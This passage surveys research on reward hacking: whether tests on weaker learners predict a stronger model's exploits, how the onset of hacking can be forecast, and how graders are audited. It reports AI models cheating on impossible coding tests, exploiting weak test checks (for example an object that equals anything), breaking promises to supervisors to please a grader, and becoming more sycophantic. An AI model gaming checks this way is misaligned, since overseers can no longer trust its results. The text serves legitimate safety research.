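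Booth and colleagues' test environment is a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each number can take nine values, which gives 6,561 reward functions. They removed those that obviously reward the wrong thing, which left 5,196.

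They trained ten agents on each reward function and ranked the functions by the true reward the agents collected during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning method and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. Changing the discount factor gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.11 means the two rankings agree on which of two reward functions is better about 55% of the time.

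A smaller experiment with 107 reward functions changed the learning algorithm itself. Across six pairs of algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. When one reward function was re-run 30 times with each of two algorithms, it kept the agent fed for about 139,000 steps with one algorithm and about 15,000 with the other, over a training run of up to a million steps.

These results count less against tests on weaker learners than they first appear to. Changing the discount factor changes the task as well as the learner. At a discount of 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value, while at 0.99 it counts for about nine-tenths. The ranking also includes reward collected throughout training, so it partly measures how fast an agent learns. Chance differences between training runs also lower any correlation. But changing the learning rate or the algorithm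 doesn't change what the designer wants, and a designer who relied on one of these rankings would have learned little about the others.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could in this environment. They could choose the algorithm, its settings and the reward. To check each reward, the researchers computed the best response to it, which is easy in such a small grid. For 53% of the participants, the best response to their reward failed the task in at least one layout.

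Many of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite ones. One participant gave the agent −0.05 when it was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and 1 when it was neither. In the study's smaller grid, the walk between food and water takes three steps in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest. The agent has a 27% chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food on a three-step walk and a 61% chance on a nine-step walk. In the hardest layout, it earns more reward by staying at the water, hungry, and collecting 0.5 at every step. So even when everyone can see the whole environment, success in one version of it doesn't show that a reward is right for another.

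Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as fitting the reward too closely to one learner. This criterion is easy to meet, since each participant tried about four rewards and an earlier one only had to do much better with one of the three algorithms. Still, some differences were very large. One participant replaced a reward that scored about 138,000 with one that scored about 1,000.

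Rewards learned from human preferences can fail in the same way. Training usually alternates between improving the agent and improving the reward model, using comparisons of the agent's own behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In one task, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, they gave the original agent between one and eight million steps of practice, collecting the same number of comparisons each time. With more practice, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained with the finished reward model ran worse.

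They suggest that the comparisons increasingly showed good running, so the reward model had little information about the clumsy behaviour that any new agent starts with and couldn't guide it past that stage. On this account, the new agent fails because it is a beginner, even though it uses the same learning algorithm as the original.

A second experiment is closer to the case of a stronger learner. The environment has two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the agent should stay in the inner one. The original agents did, so the reward models had few examples from the outer room and sometimes gave parts of it very high rewards by mistake. McKinney and colleagues then computed nearly optimal policies for the learned rewards instead of training new agents by trial and error. Some of these policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no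 true reward. The original agents had avoided this failure because they never explored the places where the learned reward was wrong. Averaging five reward models solved the problem, since the models rarely made the same mistake. Both experiments used simple tasks and a program in place of human judges.

Some rewards are less fragile. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired proxy rewards using comparisons between runs, then ran the same check on them. New policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards were nearly optimal in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations. In the diabetes simulation, though, performance got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair.

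### Do stronger models hack less?

Results from 2026 are mixed. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, though none eliminated the gap. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models.

More work on the program didn't reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap as the agents revised their programs. The typical gap stayed above zero at every step, and the worst cases often got worse. Longer tasks also had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. A stronger model may therefore hack less than a weaker one on the same task but more on the longer tasks that people give it because it is stronger.

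Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained the models themselves, which separates size from other differences. They used four sizes of one model family, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each model saw a picture with a question and had to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. The crudest reward looked only at the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals, so a model could do well by refusing harmless questions. The second also looked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a check that the output mentioned things in the picture, again by looking for keywords. A larger model then judged which outputs were reward hacking:

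| Parameters | Form only | With answer keywords | With answer and picture keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less often under every reward, but the crudest reward still made the 32-billion-parameter model worse. The judge rated the trained model's output below that of the same model before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

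Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found the opposite pattern in programming. They rewarded models for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. For example, a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. They counted a program as a hack if it earned at least 80% of the reward but less than 10% on a complete set of tests. At the end of training, hacks made up 8% of the programs written by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. A designer who tested this reward only on the smallest model would have seen little wrong with it.

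Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like pattern. Three model sizes are too few to show whether hacking jumps at some point between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters or rises steadily. Either pattern would mislead a designer who had tested only the smallest model.

During training, the 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49% at around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its reward kept rising. A designer who stopped a trial run at step 100 would have seen the pass rate near its peak, before hacking became frequent at around step 164.

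### How both can be true

A learner's tendency to hack depends on how easily it finds exploits and how easily it finds honest solutions. Greater ability makes both easier to find, so hacking rises if ability helps mainly with exploits and falls if it helps mainly with honest solutions.

Suppose an honest solution and an exploit both earn full marks, and three learners find them at these rates before training:

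| Learner | Honest solution | Exploit | Exploits as a share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% of attempts | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Medium | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| Strong | 60% | 5% | 8% |

Training makes successful attempts more common. Since exploits and honest solutions earn the same reward, both increase in proportion in a simple model of training, and the shares in the last column stay roughly the same. Someone who compares the weak and medium learners will conclude that greater ability increases hacking, while someone who compares the medium and strong ones will conclude the opposite.

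The 2026 results are consistent with this. Writing separate code for each feature, as many agents did in SpecBench, takes no special skill, but making the features work together takes a lot. Refusing every question is also easy. Stronger models gain little from such shortcuts and much more from being able to do the task. But the programming exploits in Beigi and colleagues' study require some knowledge of how testing software works, which the smallest model may not have had.

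Roth and colleagues used simple games with planted exploits, and separately varied how hard the game was and how hard the exploit was. When they made a game harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, most models hacked more. When they hid the answer file deeper among other folders, or encrypted it, the models hacked less. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) similarly reports that models that almost never hacked on standard tasks hacked more on harder versions.

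Harder tasks don't always lead to more hacking, since exploits can also become harder to carry out. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives this explanation for finding less hacking on difficult programming problems than on easier ones. It also reports that under the same reward, some models learned to hack and others didn't, and that those that did began cheating when the true reward levelled off or started to fall. This would be expected if learners turn to exploits when they can no longer improve honestly, and reach that point at different times.

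If the exploit earns more than honest work, the shares in the table change. In the three-policy example with the rewards divided by ten, honest solutions earn 0.8 and exploits earn 1. If each behaviour's probability grows in proportion to e^(λ × reward), as in the simple model, the ratio of exploits to honest solutions grows by a factor of e^(0.2λ), which is about 1,100 when λ is 35. Exploits then make up roughly half of even the weak learner's successes, provided that training gave it enough tries to find one. When λ is smaller, the same learner looks safe because exploits make up a smaller share of its successes.

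The studies also measure different things. In SpecBench, an honest failure can widen the gap as an exploit does, so part of the improvement in stronger models comes from better programming rather than less exploitation. Beigi and colleagues count only programs that pass most of the flawed tests and almost none of the complete ones, which leaves out many partial failures.

Comparisons between released models are harder to interpret because their developers also train them in different ways. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than an older one. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks under a loose instruction and 1% under a strict one, so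 the wording of a prompt could matter more than the choice of model.

Models of comparable strength can also behave very differently. On impossible programming tasks in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. The one whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples hacked in 0.6% of runs, while the one that went straight to reinforcement learning hacked in 13.9%. The two training processes differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it shows that size alone can't predict hacking.

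### Reading a pass or a failure

When a weaker learner passes a test, it shows that this learner didn't settle on an exploit in this environment with this much training. It may never have found one, or it may have been close. Beigi and colleagues asked successive versions of their model to assess fixed examples of exploits. Among versions that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that could usually explain how the examples worked were hacking 37% of the time 20 training steps later, compared with about 5% for those that rarely could.

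A learner can also pass a test when it has already learned an exploit. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3%. After 80 steps they switched back to the flawed tests, and frequent hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The absence of hacking under a good reward therefore doesn't show what the same model would do under a worse one.

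Roth and colleagues found that a model's behaviour with one kind of exploit doesn't predict its behaviour with another. The model GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of the trials where it could. When a file let it add text to what its opponent saw, it used the file in only 6% of trials. A test with only the second exploit would have made the model look safe.

A failure is more informative than a pass in one respect, because it shows that the reward permits an exploit. If the stronger learner can do everything the weaker one can, it can use the exploit too. If the exploit also earns the highest possible reward, such as ten points for passing ten tests, it is a best response for every such learner.

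Even so, a stronger learner may not use the exploit. An honest solution may earn just as much, and the stronger learner may find that solution far more often, as the strong learner in the table does. If the exploit earns less than the maximum, an honest policy beyond the weaker learner's reach may earn more. Rejecting every reward that a weak learner hacks would rule out rewards that work well for stronger learners.

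Tests on weaker learners may be more useful for comparing rewards than for approving one. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the three rewards ranked the same at all four model sizes. The crudest led to the most hacking, the one with answer keywords led to the least, and the one that added picture keywords fell in between. A designer who tried all three on the smallest model would have picked the best one for the largest. Rankings carried over much less well in the hungry-and-thirsty grid, but there the rewards were thousands of variations on four numbers, and the learning method also changed. The three rewards for picture questions differed in what they checked, and the models came from one family.

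The ranking of training algorithms changed with model size, even within that family. Yao and colleagues also compared three algorithms under a deliberately bad reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal and −1 for anything else. At 2 billion parameters, DAPO led to hacking in 67% of outputs, far more than GRPO. At 8 billion, it led to hacking in 45.5%, the lowest rate of the three. A designer who had chosen an algorithm from tests on the smallest model would have rejected DAPO.

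Runs in which a small model does learn to hack can also be useful, because they show how hacking develops. *SimHack* (2026), for instance, uses ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to forecast when a 4-billion-parameter model will start hacking.

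## Can a stronger learner's turn to reward hacking be forecast from smaller runs?

The share of a coding agent's programs that are reward hacks may change in a regular way during training, even though nobody can predict the text of its next program. Similarly, an insurer can forecast roughly how many of its customers will crash this year without knowing which ones, because individual surprises average out. If 20% of the agent's programs are hacks, a batch of 256 will contain between about 39 and 64 hacks 95% of the time, whatever the programs look like.

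To forecast the share, a designer needs to know how training changes it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact formula. Let s be 1 for an attempt that is a hack and 0 for any other, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that attempt's probability. Then

change in the hacking rate = Cov(ω, s) = average of (ω × s) − (average of ω) × (average of s)

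with the averages taken under the policy before the step. The average of ω is always 1, because the probabilities still add up to 1 afterwards. If 5% of attempts are hacks and a step makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, the covariance is 0.075 − 0.05 = 0.025, so the rate rises to 7.5%. Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, for the spread of a trait from one generation to the next.

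Training can teach a model to follow suggested answers even if the reward ignores whether it does. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with another person's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test.

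Computing ω requires the model from after the step, so the formula can account for a change only once it has happened. A forecast needs a rule for future steps. Suppose each step multiplies the odds of a hack by 1.05. Starting from one hack per 1,000 attempts, hacks make up half of all attempts after about 142 steps. Making hacks ten times rarer at the start adds only 47 steps, while reducing the growth in the odds from 5% to 3% a step adds 92. A designer who measures only how often a model hacks before training may therefore forecast badly.

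### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true reward rises and falls as training optimises a proxy. They studied chatbots whose proxy reward came from a reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they instead used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the comparisons.

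They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the initial one. The gain in true reward closely followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

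Here α measures how much the policy gains at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, where it equals α²/(4β), and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means picking the best of about 147 responses, and falls to zero when d reaches 4. Halving β doubles the peak gain to 2 and moves the peak to d = 4, or the best of about 24 million responses.

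Both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the reward model's number of parameters. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could move further before the true reward fell. Gao and colleagues also made an advance prediction. They chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment with n up to 60,000.

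But a larger reward model is a better proxy, not a more capable agent. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of agent, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less. Its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same, so a designer could have used the smaller policy to forecast where the larger one would peak. Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating further, because a model able to manipulate its proxy deliberately might break the pattern. A designer also couldn't use a smooth curve to foresee a phase transition like the one on the motorway ramps.

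The reinforcement learning formula also fits *direct alignment*, in which a model learns from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures true performance by how often GPT-4 prefers the model's responses, and reports that the formula has half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fits about equally well, so the data don't single out one formula.

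Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K reaches about log M, moving further from the initial policy can't help. Ten times as much data raises log M by only 2.3, which justifies only a slightly looser limit. The derivation assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, much as Marklund and colleagues assume independent outcomes.

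Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak true reward when the labels had no noise, and about 95% when they did. For the smallest proxy, the rule, which uses the square root of log M, explained 99.2% of the variation, and a version using log M itself explained 99.0%. The two versions fit these data almost equally well but make different predictions for larger datasets, so the fit doesn't show which one to extrapolate with. The results also don't cover a stronger learner, because the experiments selected or reweighted responses from one fixed model.

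### Simulating the onset of hacking

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva forecast the timing of hacking directly in *SimHack*. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks.

The models solved programming problems from the website LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or a weaker check with a loophole. In one version, the prompt mentioned a testing function without showing it, and the weaker check ran whatever function of that name the model had written. In the other, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the weaker check used only those.

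A detector classified every attempt as correct, hack or other. With the testing-function loophole, it counted an attempt as a hack if the model's own tests accepted its wrong program. It also counted an attempt as a hack if those tests were harmful, for example because they would accept a program that always returns 0, even when the submitted program was correct. With the example tests, a hack had to pass every example and fail every other test, so a partly correct program was classified as "other".

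The simulator ignores the model's billions of parameters and tracks only the probabilities of the three categories on each problem. To get the starting values, the researchers sampled about 1,000 attempts per problem from the larger model before its reinforcement learning began. At each simulated step, the program takes the problems that are next in the training order, draws a category at random for each attempt, and updates the probabilities:

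new S ∝ α(B) × S + β(B)

S stands for the probabilities on one problem, B for the batch of categories just drawn, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The factor α (unrelated to the α in the scaling laws) strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The term β adds new ones, including some that spread from other problems in the batch. The working version applies the update to the logarithms of the hacks-to-other and correct-to-other ratios, and smooths it over successive steps.

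Suppose 10% of the first attempts at a problem are correct, 1% are hacks and 89% are neither. Suppose also that each update adds 0.5 to the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to attempts that are neither, and 0.1 to the logarithm of the ratio of correct attempts to attempts that are neither. Hacks then make up 7% of attempts after four updates, 44% after nine and 56% after ten.

The size of an update depends on how an attempt's reward compares with the others on the same problem. To imitate the training algorithm, the simulator computes each attempt's weight by subtracting the average reward for that problem and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of 16 attempts is a hack that earns 3.5 and the rest earn 0.5, the hack gets a weight of 3.9. If eight of the others are correct and also earn 3.5, its weight is 0.9. A lone hack on a hard problem is reinforced over four times as strongly as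 the same hack on a problem the model can often solve.

The researchers collected 325 training runs with 33 recipes, where a recipe is a starting model, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate. For the main forecast, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all using the same recipe. They then simulated eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model 100 times each and compared the results with real runs. On average, the forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3%. The rank correlation between forecast and real onsets across the eight recipes was 0.85.

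They also tried estimating each recipe's onset from real runs of that same recipe, splitting ten runs at random into two sets of five and using one set to predict the other. This did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, because onset varies a lot from run to run. The 23.5% therefore measures how much two such sets differ. A designer who made a single trial run at full size would learn less about the next run than one might expect.

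One recipe, with a low learning rate, had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because its runs never reached onset and the researchers recorded the last step for all of them. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the other method. The simulator's advantage was much smaller for early onsets, which matter most for safety. In predicting the step by which a fifth of runs had reached onset, its average loss was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the other method.

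The forecasts were good enough to help choose a training order. Deng and colleagues simulated various orders of the same problems, picked four promising ones they had designed by hand, and trained models on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and before it began the models solved slightly more problems without hacking. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this groups the hard problems late in training, when there are few correct attempts to compete with the hacks. Hacking also began earlier when models made more attempts per problem, as would be expected if each attempt is another chance to discover a hack.

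The simulator can also show which problems spread hacking to others. With the example-test loophole, most programs that passed only the examples were ordinary failures. Programs that stored the example answers were much rarer, but they eventually became dominant. One program written for the problem with the highest estimated influence returned the right answer for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.

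The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one large run about 49, so the method saves compute only for a designer who wants to compare several recipes or whose main run needs much more compute.

These forecasts covered two loopholes that the researchers already knew about and had a detector for. The models came from one family, were trained on the same problems, and differed in size by a factor of about seven. The simulator also uses hacks seen in the small runs to estimate how hacks spread, so it has no data to fit for an exploit that only the larger model can find.

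A designer can instead extrapolate from the start of the main run. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that, in experiments with 13 language models, the main direction of change in a model's parameters evolved linearly during training. Extrapolating from an early stretch made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. But this method forecasts ability, and the early stretch contains no information about how the model will use an exploit it discovers later.

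### Training an adversary first

To look for unknown exploits, a designer can train a model to find them before the main run. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, a separate paper from the study of flawed tests described earlier, set two networks against each other. The Hacker, a language model, tries to score highly on a fixed reward model. The Auditor examines the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

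R + λ × log A

minus a penalty for moving away from its starting policy. It therefore gains by finding responses that score well and also look genuine to the Auditor. The Auditor trains on responses that people preferred and on suspicious responses from the Hacker. A response is suspicious if it scores higher than the preferred one but gets there by changing the reward model's activity in a different direction.

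The Auditor then stays fixed while the main policy trains on the reward R × A^γ, where γ sets how severe the reduction is. With γ at 1, a response that scores 10 but has a 20% chance of being genuine receives a reward of 2.

In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model could solve programming tasks honestly or exploit the visible tests. It exploited them in 3.8% of cases before reinforcement learning, 56.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 18.4% after training with the Auditor. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's outputs instead left the rate at 32.3%. The model also passed slightly more of the held-out tests with the Auditor than without.

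An exploit that the Hacker finds is useful evidence because the designer can inspect it and repair the reward. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the Hacker starts from the same model as the main policy and is penalized for moving far from it. Its search therefore covers what a model of that ability can find nearby, and a more capable policy may find exploits elsewhere. The experiments used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and even there the fixed Auditor left a good deal of exploitation in place (the remaining 18.4%).

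A designer can test how well the adversary finds exploits by planting some of varying difficulty in the reward and counting how many it finds. If it misses half of them, its failure to find real exploits is weak evidence that none exist. The count applies only to exploits like the planted ones, which someone had to think of. The designer should also watch for effects outside the task. Beigi and colleagues found that a model trained only to exploit programming tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, although it wasn't rewarded for this.

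### Forecasting a disposition

Particular exploits depend on the task, but a tendency to look for them may carry over from one task to another. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, now prioritises forecasting such tendencies. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do, so Apollo's researchers study how trends in training shape behaviour.

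One such tendency is to serve the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. A model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two motives by training two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task.

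They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second, so the effect of beliefs about the grader had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, on reward hacking raised its average shift towards what the grader rewarded from 33 points to 86.

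With this measurement, a designer can predict which side the late model will tend to take when it thinks the grader and the developers disagree. To predict its actions, the designer would also need to know what the model believes the grader rewards and which ways of earning that reward it can find. The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test with a good grader would have made it look safer.

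The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This was a small project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

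Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Training in more environments can make a general strategy overtake habits that are each useful in only one. Suppose a model has a useful habit for each environment, which it uses in 1% of attempts there. In one in a million attempts, it instead uses a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Each training step multiplies the odds of whatever worked by 1.05. After 400 steps in a single environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the habit is still 10,000 times as common as the general strategy. If the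 400 steps are divided equally among four environments, each habit grows for only 100 steps, while the general strategy grows for all 400 and ends up about 230 times as common as each habit.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same conclusion. In this model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The threshold is nearly a straight line when variety is plotted against initial frequency on logarithmic scales. Applying such a line to a real model requires an estimate of how common reward-seeking was before training. In Redwood Research's less mathematical behavioural selection model, the outcome also depends on both what training selects for and how likely each pattern of thought was beforehand.

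The prediction also suggests that cheap trials that train a small model in one environment are flawed, because they favor habits specific to that environment, which may lose their advantage in the main run.

### A test plan

Before training a large coding agent on a test-based reward, a designer should run trials with learners of several sizes, using problems as varied as those in the main run. Each size needs several runs because the onset of hacking varies so much. The designer can then fit a forecast to all but the largest trial model and record its prediction for that model before running it, as Gao and colleagues did with best-of-n. If the prediction fails, the designer has no basis for extrapolating to a larger agent. Success across a sevenfold difference in size is good evidence about the next sevenfold difference, but much weaker evidence about a hundredfold one.

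The smaller learners may be able to use an exploit that they would never discover on their own, so the designer should help them with more attempts, hints, or worked examples of exploits that the adversary found. The designer can then measure how fast an exploit spreads once found, separately from how easily a learner finds it. Suppose the odds of hacking grow by 5% per training step in the helped learners, and samples from the large model before training contain one hack per 100,000 attempts. At the same rate of growth, hacks would make up half of the large model's attempts after about 236 steps. If the growth rate rises with model size across the trials, the designer should expect the large model to reach that point sooner.

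The designer needs a separate measure of the true objective throughout, such as hidden tests kept out of training (as in SpecBench) or people's judgements of a random sample of attempts. The sample should include attempts the detector labelled correct, since a detector built for known exploits may miss new ones. If 1% of attempts are hacks, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

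Finally, the designer should fix the stopping points before the main run begins. The proxy reward will probably still be rising when hacking starts, which makes it tempting to continue. Repeatedly checking the hidden tests to choose the best stopping point afterwards would also make those tests part of the optimisation. The median forecast is a poor stopping point, because half of all runs reach onset before it. Even at the 20th percentile, hacks already make up half of the attempts in one run in five. A limit of 5% hacks gives more time to react. In the example with 1% hacks at the start, the rate passes 5% at the fourth update, six updates before onset.

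The plan should also include a stopping rule for surprises. If the proxy reward rises much faster than forecast while the hidden measure stays flat, the agent may have found an exploit that none of the smaller learners found, and someone should stop the run and read what the agent is submitting.
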